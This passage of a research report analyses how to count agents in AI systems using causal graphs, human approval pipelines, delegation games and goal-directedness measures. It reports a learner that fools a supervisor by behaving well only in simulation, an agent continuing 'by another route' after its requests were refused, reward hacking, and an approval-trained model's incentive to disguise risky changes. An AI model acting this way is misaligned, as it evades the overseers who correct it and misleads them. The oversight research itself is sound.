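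However, opponents can share weights. Suppose one network learns chess by playing both White and Black, and each side gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a draw. A single agent that valued both rewards would get a total of 1 from every game, so it would have no reason to prefer any move. Yet the network learns to play well for both sides. Two agents with a common decision rule, whose rewards give them opposite goals, describe its behaviour much better. The way they play changes together during training because they share weights.

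### The absent-minded driver

Fox and colleagues allow one decision rule to govern several decisions. They call this absent-mindedness and define it in a causal graph as a decision-rule node with arrows to more than one decision. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the same rule.

The driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart uses one rule in this way. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, there are three possible outcomes:

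| Outcome | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Drives past both | p² | 1 |

The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². Its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Always leaving earns 0, and always continuing earns 1.

The driver therefore gains by randomising, which a forgetful agent with separate rules and no opponent never does. Forgetful Bob needed one coin toss before the game to make his two moves match, but the driver wants to act differently at the two exits. A single toss before the journey would commit the driver to the same action at both, giving an expected payoff of at most 1.

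A language model can be in the driver's position when two of its instances receive the same context. In one of Zeng and colleagues' workflows, three instances with the same weights answer a question independently, and another role combines their answers. If the three receive identical prompts, their answers are three draws from one decision rule, and they would be identical if sampling had no randomness.

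### What role prompts change

According to Fox and colleagues, two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations. A tool call and an answer meet this condition if the modeller describes both as text written in response to text, but not if the modeller describes the call as a choice between tools and the answer as a number. The weights are the same under both descriptions, so the practical question is whether the model's instances receive different inputs.

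Role prompts let two instances of one network reliably choose different actions. Suppose the writer and the reader are two such instances, and the payoff is 2 if their formats differ and 0 if they match. With identical prompts, both use format 1 with the same probability p, so the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1, when p = 1/2. If one prompt begins with "writer" and the other with "reader", the network can learn to use a different format for each and get a payoff of 2. Similarly, numbered exit signs would let the absent-minded driver leave at the second exit every time.

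| Task | Best expected payoff with identical inputs | Best expected payoff with distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original job (1 for matching on format 0, 2 for matching on format 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Job that pays 2 for different formats | 1 | 2 |
| Motorway exits | 4/3 | 4 |

The label can be a turn number instead of a role. AgentFlow's memory records the number of each turn, so its planner can distinguish the third turn from the fourth even though it uses the same weights for both.

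A network given role prompts still computes one function, but its output can differ by role. If the network is flexible enough, it can learn any pair of rules that two separate networks could. The modeller can then draw one mechanism node per role, and the absent-minded agent becomes a forgetful one, because each instance receives its role but not the other instance's observations or actions. The published method then applies again, provided that the experimenter can fix one role without disturbing the other. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that training doesn't keep the roles fully separate.

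Role prompts let the writer and the reader behave differently, but they don't determine how many owners there are, because two instances that behave differently may still serve one goal. A prompt could also give the roles different goals, for example by telling the reader to save disk space even if the job fails. We can then use the same tests as before to check whether the reader's rule responds to disk space for its own sake.

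### Copies as one agent with imperfect recall

Tewolde and colleagues treat several copies of one AI system in the same environment as a single agent with imperfect recall, because one copy may not know what another has learned. For example, a developer might test a system in simulation before using it in the real world, where it won't know how it acted in the simulation. If the system can't tell the two apart, it has to use the same rule in both, like the absent-minded driver at the exits.

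The organisation in *Avalon-M1* fits this description well. A message reaches a specialist only at its next turn, so one instance often acts before it learns what another has done. The instances can read one another's full records, which reduces what the organisation as a whole forgets. An engineer could therefore describe the nine instances as one distributed agent whose memory is poor but can be improved.

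This description doesn't imply that the agent will coordinate its decisions perfectly, because reinforcement learning usually changes a network in small steps.

In the original job, suppose the two instances have role prompts and the network can independently adjust a and b, their probabilities of picking format 1. The slope of the expected payoff is 3b − 1 with respect to a, and 3a − 1 with respect to b. A single network that follows the slope of the shared payoff changes a and b at these rates, and so would two separate networks that each follow the slope of the same payoff with respect to their own probability. If both probabilities start at 0.3, they fall until both instances use format 0, but if they start at 0.4, they rise until both use format 1.

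With this kind of training, the result depends on the model's initial behavior, not on whether the two roles share an owner. A developer who wanted format 1 could make both roles use it together during training, which would expose the network to a payoff that neither role could reach by changing alone.

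## Is a person working with a model one agent or two?

When a person works with a model, the modeller has to decide how to draw the person's behaviour. In some published graphs the person is a chance node, like the fixed calculator, while in others, such as the graph of the assistance game, the person makes decisions. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies people as agents, because people usually adapt when told that their actions have different consequences. But they add that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

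### A person who can override the system

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies learning systems whose actions a supervisor can change. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to another state. The paper's modified-action version adds a function that gives the probability of each action taking effect, given the state and the system's policy. The same function can represent a damaged motor or a person who blocks dangerous actions.

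Kenton and colleagues give an example of this process in which a person can override a learning system's choices. In their graph, a chance node X between each of the system's decisions and the next state represents the action that takes effect. As before, the system's decisions share one colour. The person appears only in the mechanism of X, which specifies when an override happens. An edge runs from that mechanism to the system's decision rule, because a system that maximises reward has a reason to take overrides into account.

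But some learning algorithms ignore overrides. In an experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a system chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completes it properly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the system chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system receives −3.

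| Learning algorithm | Where it chooses to work | What it does in simulation | What it tries to do in reality | Reward where it chose to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 3 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the system's later choices will always take effect. Langlois and Everitt prove that it learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Evolution strategies instead compare the total rewards of whole policies, so they found one that fools the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the systems that keep getting caught arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. But because of the same assumption about later choices, Q-learning failed in another test to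 avoid a bottle of whisky that made its later moves unreliable.

The discovery method can fail to identify a Q-learner as an agent (the argument is the author's own). Suppose a coin toss always replaces the system's choice between left and right, and only left earns a reward. The Q-learner observes both moves, learns that left is worth more, and chooses left. If the experimenter moves the reward to the right, the Q-learner chooses right, although its choice has no effect in either case. The edge from the utility's mechanism to its decision rule fails the purpose test, so the method finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues exclude such learners by assuming that agents always play best responses.

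The supervisor is a chance node because the override rule stays the same whatever the supervisor wants. If accidents became more expensive and the supervisor began to intervene earlier to prevent them, X would be a decision and the graph would need a second agent.

### A person whose opinions change

In the example of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, the user is a chance node in a different position. Some researchers worry that recommenders push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Everitt and others therefore proposed this reward in 2021, with clicks predicted from the user's original opinion. In their graph, the recommendation affects the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the predicted clicks. The recommender therefore appears to have no incentive to change the user's opinion.

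Whether this is true depends on how engineers build the user model. Suppose half of all users click on a feed of mild posts. A feed of extreme posts gets clicks from 80% of the users whose opinions it changes and from 30% of the others. If it changes the opinions of a share s of users, past data will show a click rate of

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s.

If s is 0.2, a model fitted to those data predicts 40% for extreme posts, and the recommender shows mild posts. If s is 0.6, the model predicts 60%, and the recommender shows extreme posts. (The numbers are the author's own.) The recommender's goal therefore depends on how people react. If engineers instead estimated what users would click with their opinions unchanged, the prediction would stay at 30% and the recommender would keep showing mild posts.

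The mechanised graph of the version fitted to past clicks has a path from the mechanism for the user's later opinion, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the recommender is influencing the user in a goal-directed way. They conclude that one can reliably infer incentives from an ordinary graph only if no edges run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

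The user remains a chance node because the graph does not represent their reactions as serving a goal. A user who avoided clicking on extreme posts in order to see fewer of them would be making a decision. To represent this, the modeller would have to add the clicks and a utility that depends on the posts the user sees next.

### An approval pipeline

Many people who work with models have a more active role, in which the model proposes something and the person approves or refuses it. Suppose a coding model proposes a change to a program. If the person approves it, the change works with probability 0.9 and pays 1, and otherwise fails and costs c. A refusal pays 0. (The calculations on this pipeline are the author's own.) The expected payoff of approving is

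0.9 − 0.1c,

so approval is right only if c is below 9. If c is 1, approving is worth 0.8. If c is 20, it is worth −1.1.

The experimenter tests what kind of node the approval is by raising c from 1 to 20 and telling the person. An attentive reviewer starts refusing, which reveals an edge from the mechanism of the payoff to the reviewer's decision rule. An automatic approver keeps approving, and if no other change to the payoff alters their behaviour either, the approval is a chance node. The increase has to be large enough, because an attentive reviewer would still approve if c rose only to 5.

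For the purpose test, the experimenter announces that every proposed change will go ahead whatever the reviewer answers. An attentive reviewer then has no reason to answer differently when c rises. Some reviewers might still start refusing, perhaps to put their objection on record. That response fails the test because its purpose is outside the graph.

A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer approves automatically. If c is 1 and all proposals look alike, the attentive reviewer approves every one too. Approval is right when the probability of success is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and about 95% for c = 20.

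### Training for approval or for the outcome

The number of agents also depends on the model's training. Suppose the model can propose either the change described above, which we call bold, or a cautious one. The cautious change yields 0.5 if it works but fails just 1% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.495 − 0.01c. It is the better choice if c is above 4.5.

One model is trained with the pipeline's payoff as its reward. A second model gets a reward of 1 whenever the reviewer approves, and it proposes the bold change if the reviewer would approve both changes. The table shows what happens when c is 20, after the person has learned the new cost and the developers have retrained the model. The graph has one node for the payoff and, for the second model, a separate node for its reward.

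| Model trained for | Reviewer | Proposal | Expected payoff | Agents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outcome | attentive | cautious | 0.295 | 1 (person and model merged) |
| outcome | automatic | cautious | 0.295 | 1 (the model) |
| approval | attentive | cautious | 0.295 | 2 |
| approval | automatic | bold | −1.1 | 1 (the model) |

The higher cost changes the proposal if either the person or the model adapts to the payoff, so the first three pipelines behave alike even though their graphs differ. An experimenter can distinguish the attentive reviewers from the automatic one by telling the person about the new cost without retraining the model. Attentive reviewers then refuse the bold change, while the automatic one approves it.

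In the first row, the person and the model share a payoff node. If the person's payoff and the model's reward had separate nodes, there would be two agents, as there were with the main agent and its sub-agent. In the third row, leaving out the model's reward would merge the two agents into one, as leaving out the operator's earnings did for the search service.

The two kinds of training also give the model different incentives to influence the reviewer. When c is 20, a model trained for approval earns more reward if it can make a bold change look cautious, but a model trained for the outcome has no incentive to do this because an approved bold change would lower its reward.

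### Do people respond to the stakes?

Experiments on AI advice come close to the test of raising c. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure details in films and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

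In the two of these experiments where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, the money made them consult it less often.

| | Requests for advice (of 6), no money at stake | Requests for advice, money at stake | Correct answers, no money at stake | Correct answers, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment with stakes | 5.44 | 4.93 | 10% | 17% |
| Second experiment with stakes | 5.27 | 4.53 | 11% | 16% |

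The participants as a group therefore responded only modestly to the stakes. With money at stake, participants with access to the AI declined to answer 2% of the time in the first experiment and 8% in the second, compared with 21% and 41% for those without it.

This is weaker evidence of automatic approval than it seems (the argument is the author's own). A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so c was 1 and answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely right than wrong. In the first experiment, participants with AI access and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. They lost about 6 cents per question, but they may have weighed the stakes correctly and lost money because they trusted bad advice. A $2 penalty would have been a better test, since answering would then have been worthwhile only at over 95% confidence.

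The AI's reliability can change too. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) that covertly varied its accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. Because the change was covert, the experiments show how well people notice errors, but not whether they would adapt if told that the AI had become less reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people decline advice as rarely when it is usually right.

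### Approving a coding agent's actions

Data from coding agents are closer to the approval pipeline. Such an agent used to ask for approval by default before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The same person may therefore be a decision-maker when reviewing a plan and close to a chance node when approving commands.

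Since most commands are probably safe, the 97% could also come from attentive users. Anthropic therefore commissioned a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop suggests that reviewers respond more automatically as they work, though testers who saw many requests may also have been less careful from the start.

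The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a failure, and approving commands without reading them may have been a sensible way to finish a paid task. Most testers' decision rules barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. Because the test varied the command but not the consequences of failure, it does not show whether those rules would change if the testers had more to lose.

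Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their habits with real projects. 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still did. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action, the opposite of what we would expect if higher stakes made reviewers more careful. But the survey compares different people, who may use different tools and safeguards, so it can't show what one developer would do if the stakes rose.

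Some careless approvals are due to requests that tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive users to approve everything. A reviewer who can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones can only compare c with the average risk, so even an attentive one will approve every request or none.

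Users can also move from approving actions to interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of the agent's turns to interrupting about 9%. For these users, the modified-action process is a better model than the approval pipeline. An interruption is a decision if the user would interrupt more or less often when the consequences changed, which usage data alone can't establish.

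An override may have little effect if the system tries to work around it. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from growing trust, according to the same study.

A person can also decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Some participants judged every action, while others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. In a causal graph, an "allow" or "never" rule is the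 person's decision, and the gate that applies it is a chance node. An "ask" rule postpones the decision.

Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. About 60% of the actions beyond the task went through in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that judged every action (calculated from the published figures). Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went through under standing rules.

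In the products that Anthropic describes, a classifier now handles most of these approvals by default. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the controlled test. While its weights are frozen, it is a chance node, and the person who relies on it no longer makes the individual decisions.

### People who leave all the actions to a model

A person who hands over every decision still cares about the result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation with human *principals*, who have payoffs but take no actions, and machine *agents*, which act for them. Each principal has one agent, whose utility may differ from the principal's.

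When a principal does badly, the agent may want the wrong thing or may be poor at getting what it wants. Sourbut and colleagues measure the two separately:

- *Individual alignment* compares the principal's and the agent's utilities over all possible outcomes, after rescaling both so that only preferences matter. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is the share of its attainable utility that the agent achieves, given what the other agents do. It is 1 for a best response and 0 for the worst response.

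In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues rescale each utility by subtracting its mean and dividing the result by its Euclidean norm. Alignment is then 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two utilities (this report's simplification).

Suppose an automatic approver's model can make the bold change, the cautious change or no change. (This example is also the author's own.)

| Cost of failure | Bold | Cautious | No change |
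|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.8 | 0.485 | 0 |
| c = 20 | −1.1 | 0.295 | 0 |

If developers trained the model for the outcome when c was 1, and c has since risen to 20, the model still makes bold changes. Its capability is 1, because it does the best it can under the old payoffs, but its alignment with the person has fallen to about 0.09. Another model might share the person's current preferences but never manage to change anything, which gives it an alignment of 1 and a capability of about 0.79. The person gets −1.1 from the first model and 0 from the second. Retraining the first model on the new value of c would correct its preferences, whereas the second needs more skill.

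Sourbut and colleagues prove that any combination of alignment and capability is possible. They also find that alignment is much easier than capability to estimate from data on outcomes and payoffs. To estimate capability, an observer has to know what else the agent could have achieved, which an agent that always behaves the same way may never reveal.

Good delegates can still fail their principals when their choices interfere with each other. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

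Sourbut and colleagues therefore add two measures for the group. *Collective alignment* describes how similar the agents' preferences are. *Collective capability* describes how well the agents work together. For agents that play best responses, it is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible average payoff that they manage to close. For the writer and the reader, the worst equilibrium pays 2/3 and the best outcome pays 2. At format 0 they get 1, so their collective capability is

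(1 − 2/3) / (2 − 2/3) = 1/4.

The measure is 1 at format 1, as it would be for a single owner who could compare all pairs of picks (the author's own calculation). It shows how close several agents come to the result one agent could achieve, but it does not determine how many agents there are.

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible average payoff. The limit is the sum of a term for misalignment between principals and agents, a remainder, and

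r* × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)].

Here w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their payoff in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst they might get given their individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, and r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder can be zero if the agents have identical preferences, or if their utilities weight the principals in the same proportions as the principals' own payoffs do. Without the right weights, even perfectly aligned and capable agents may sacrifice a large benefit to one person for a small benefit to another.

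Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying each measure while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' payoffs rose as each measure increased, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games.

Delegation games can't describe an attentive reviewer, because their principals never act, and Sourbut and colleagues leave adding principals who act to future work. Delegation games can describe a person who approves automatically, but the discovery method misses that person. When the person relies on a model trained for approval, no decision rule responds to the person's payoff for its own sake, so the method labels that payoff a chance node. It identifies only the model as an agent, even though the person bears the expected loss of 1.1.

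## How could the count be measured in a running system?

Leave-one-out discovery becomes expensive even for small systems. The model that calls a tool has five variables and five mechanism nodes, which form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. If every node has two settings, the other eight nodes have 2⁸ = 256 combinations for each pair, so the experimenter may need 90 × 256 = 23,040 comparisons to establish which edges are missing. Many comparisons can reuse the same data. The experimenter has to observe each node under the 2⁹ = 512 settings of the other nine, which makes 5,120 different experiments. (The cost calculations in this section are the author's own.)

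Real mechanisms have far more than two settings. Assumption 5 allows any deterministic rule, and the number of possible rules grows quickly even if every variable has only two values.

| Variable | Number of parents | Possible deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0 | 2 |
| Call | 1 | 4 |
| Tool's output | 1 | 4 |
| Answer | 3 | 256 |
| Task success | 2 | 16 |

To find everything that the rule for calls responds to, the experimenter would have to train the model under each combination of the other four mechanisms. That takes 2 × 4 × 256 × 16 = 32,768 training runs, and the rule for answers takes another 512. In a real system, the call and the answer are texts, so nobody could list the possible rules.

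Finding an edge takes much less work than ruling one out. Two training runs with different rewards can show that a decision rule responds to the reward, and two more can show whether the response stops when the decision affects nothing. An engineer with a good guess about the graph can therefore test that guess with a few well-chosen changes. Kenton and colleagues made such guesses by reasoning about how rational agents would respond. They did not run their algorithms on trained systems, and none of the later work discussed here runs the full method on one.

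Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, solve the reverse problem. They start with an agent that always adapts optimally and use its choices to work out the causal graph around it. In their example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the value of a variable A, which is 0 with probability 0.7 when a variable B is 0. The experimenter sets B to 0 in a share q of trials and forces A to 1 in the rest. Guessing 0 is right with probability 0.7q and guessing 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q, so the agent changes its guess at q = 5/7. An experimenter who sees the change there can infer that the probability is 0.7. But the method requires knowing in advance which nodes are decisions and utilities, so it can't be used to count the agents.

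### Scores instead of yes-or-no answers

A cheaper approach is to score how well a goal explains some behaviour, and to do this for the components separately and for the whole group. The prediction errors in the voting simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues were one such score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines another, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(D | what the agent observes at D) − log(1/n) ) ].

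The sum runs over the decisions D in the set the modeller has chosen, and n is the number of options at each. The expectation E is over the system's actual behaviour. The candidates for p are predictions derived from one utility function. For each expected utility the system could reach, the candidate is the most random policy that reaches it. The score is therefore how much better the best of these predictions does than random guessing.

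Suppose a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this an 80% chance, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69.

The highest possible score for a set of decisions is the sum of log n over the set. The same utility function has to predict all the decisions, which makes the score useful for comparing a group with its members. The researchers tested the measure only on single agents in a small grid world. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of the optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task. So if almost any behaviour would reach a goal, a group's success in reaching it is little evidence that the group is pursuing it.

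Computing MEG requires access to the environment, since the experimenter must find out what other policies would have achieved. The choice of variables also matters, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions. Scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore be pointless.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

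GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance).

A system with weak abilities still scores 1 if it makes full use of them. A system that behaves randomly scores 0, and one that does worse than random scores below 0.

The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model a separate task, estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how good a tower the model would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build the towers despite disturbances, and to do all of this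 with unknown heights. The researchers ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it still fell short. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the model.

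Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. They also tested each model by itself, without the software that would make it part of a pipeline. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that its agent behaved consistently when a task changed but stayed equally difficult, but that it reacted to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. An experimenter who changes a payoff through a prompt could accidentally trigger such a reaction.

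### Scoring the writer and the reader

Both measures can score the writer and the reader separately and as a pair, though neither was designed to count agents. The rest of this subsection is the author's own working. When each component is scored separately, the other's rule stays fixed. When they are scored as a pair, the set contains both decisions and the utility is the job's payoff.

| Format used by both | Measure | Writer | Reader | Pair |
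|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MEG | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1 | GD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | MEG | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0 | GD | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

When both components use format 0, each does the best it can given the other's choice, but the pair earns 1 when it could earn 2. Random picks would earn 3/4 on average, so the pair's GD is (1 − 3/4)/(2 − 3/4) = 0.2. Its MEG is low because the most random way to earn 1 is for each component to pick format 1 two thirds of the time, which predicts the pair's behavior badly. The best available prediction has each component pick format 1 with a probability of about 0.42.

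High scores for the components and a low score for the pair are therefore evidence of two agents, although a single owner that improves its rules in small steps could produce the same pattern. At format 1, all the scores are at their maximum, so they provide no evidence either way.

The sign of the pair's score also matters. The two controllers that share a disk each value only their own job, and they get a total of 2, the lowest of any combination. With that total as the utility, the pair has the maximum MEG of 1.39, because MEG is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success, but its GD is −1. An engineer who looked only at the MEG would mistake two agents that ignore the total for a single agent with a strong interest in it.

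### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think such scores can't be objective, and they offer several difficult cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. No policy is better than any other, so they argue that random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

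MEG handles both cases sensibly (this argument is the author's own). If every policy has the same expected utility, the only candidate for p is the completely random policy, so every behaviour scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. They are right, but this isn't a problem, because the experiment can't provide any evidence about the goal. To get such evidence, the experimenter would need to repeat the experiment with cheese in the grid.

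Their objection about the description of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that approaches cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything yellow, and one experiment rarely separates these goals. This ambiguity often doesn't matter for counting agents. If reversing one payoff changes two components' decisions, the experimenter has learned that both respond to that payoff, however the goal is described. But the description can change the count when it determines whether two accounts appear as one total or as separate payoffs.

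Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals from the weights of neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This casts doubt on counting agents by inspecting weights, but not on behavioural tests, since giving the networks some examples from each task should easily show which task each had learned.

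### Joint plans or separate ones?

In Rajcic and Søgaard's example of the two mice, an observer can treat cooperation and competition as rival hypotheses and compare how well each predicts the mice's moves. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built a program that does this for groups. It considers two ways of planning:

- In *best response*, an agent treats the others' predicted behaviour as part of the environment and maximises its own reward.
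- In *joint planning*, an agent imagines a single team agent that controls every member and maximises their total reward. It then plays its own part in the team's plan.

The program can combine these, for example by having one agent best respond to a team of two. It starts with equal probabilities for all the arrangements it includes and updates them with Bayes' rule. Under each arrangement, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected reward under that arrangement and β measures how reliably agents pick the better action.

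Shum and colleagues tested the program on nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two must reach it at the same moment. The program and 37 people inferred from the hunters' moves who was cooperating with whom. Both could often identify a team after one move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one took a hare, and the people and the program both revised their answers. The program's predictions of the next move had a correlation above 0.7 with people's predictions, and a version without joint planning did worse.

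The comparison shows that the program reasons about teams much as people do. It doesn't show that either is right, because the researchers had no independent record of who was on which team.

The test clearly distinguishes separate best responses from joint planning when the writer and the reader both use format 0, but barely does so when both use format 1 (the author's own calculation). Suppose each component knows the other's usual format, and β is 5, as in the prediction experiment. If both use format 0, a best responder values format 0 at 1 and format 1 at 0, while a joint planner values them at 1 and 2. The behaviour is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under separate best responses. If both use format 1, the behaviour is almost equally likely under both hypotheses.

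The reliability of the factor of 22,000 depends on how accurate the two models of planning are. Neither model describes a single network that learned in small steps, which could also stay at format 0. A result in favour of joint planning would not identify an owner either, because separate agents can each imagine the same team agent and follow its plan.

Larger groups make the search much harder. There are 5 ways to divide three components into teams, but 21,147 ways to divide nine, the number of roles in the organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly.

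### Coordination among language models

Statistical tests of coordination avoid this search because they don't need a list of teams or goals. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for group-level structure in groups of language models, beyond what is present in the individual models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the experiment, in which each of ten agents proposes a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

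The group does poorly at this task when all the agents react alike. If the total is 10 too high and every agent lowers its number by 10, the next total is 90 too low (the author's own example). The group does better if some agents change their numbers and others keep theirs the same.

Riedl used information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources carry about an outcome into parts. One part, *synergy*, is available only from a combination of sources. Riedl randomly assigned groups to three conditions. Groups in the control condition had strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Instructing agents to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the agents were both integrated with and different from one another.

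Synergy is evidence of coordination, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being one agent, as two examples of the author's own show. Suppose the writer and the reader pick formats by tossing separate fair coins, and a log records whether the picks matched. The two picks together determine the next log entry, but neither alone helps to predict it. The system therefore has one bit of synergy, even though it contains no agents. Suppose instead that a single owner has permanently set both components to format 1. Nothing varies, so there is no information to decompose and the synergy is zero.

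### Cheating that spreads

Components can also influence one another strongly without pursuing a shared goal. Suppose many language-model agents work on separate tasks, each with its own reward, and half of them see a neighbour cheat. Of those, 40% cheat too, compared with 2% of the others. (The example and its numbers are the author's own.)

A test that checks only for dependence between agents would easily detect this. Overall, 21% of the agents cheat, and an observer would need 0.74 bits per agent to know which ones. Knowing which agents had seen a neighbour cheat would provide 0.19 of those bits.

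Yet cheating can spread in this way without a common owner. An agent that sees a neighbour cheat learns what is possible or normal, and may use that information for its own reward. In the causal graph, the neighbour's action is an observation that affects the agent's choice, as the writer's pick does when the reader can see it. The agent may also just copy what it sees, in which case it would cheat even after seeing that the neighbour's cheat earned nothing. To show that two agents share a goal, an experimenter would have to change one agent's payoff while holding its behaviour fixed, and find that the other agent still responds.

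### A test protocol

The author proposes the following protocol for combining these tools. It is meant for systems whose components an engineer can retrain or reliably inform about changes.

1. List the variables, the possible owners and the period over which components may adapt. For each possible division into agents, write down a prediction that another division contradicts.
2. For each component, change a payoff that its decisions affect, let it adapt, and repeat the change with its decisions cut off from their effects. Treat a component that never adapts as part of the environment.
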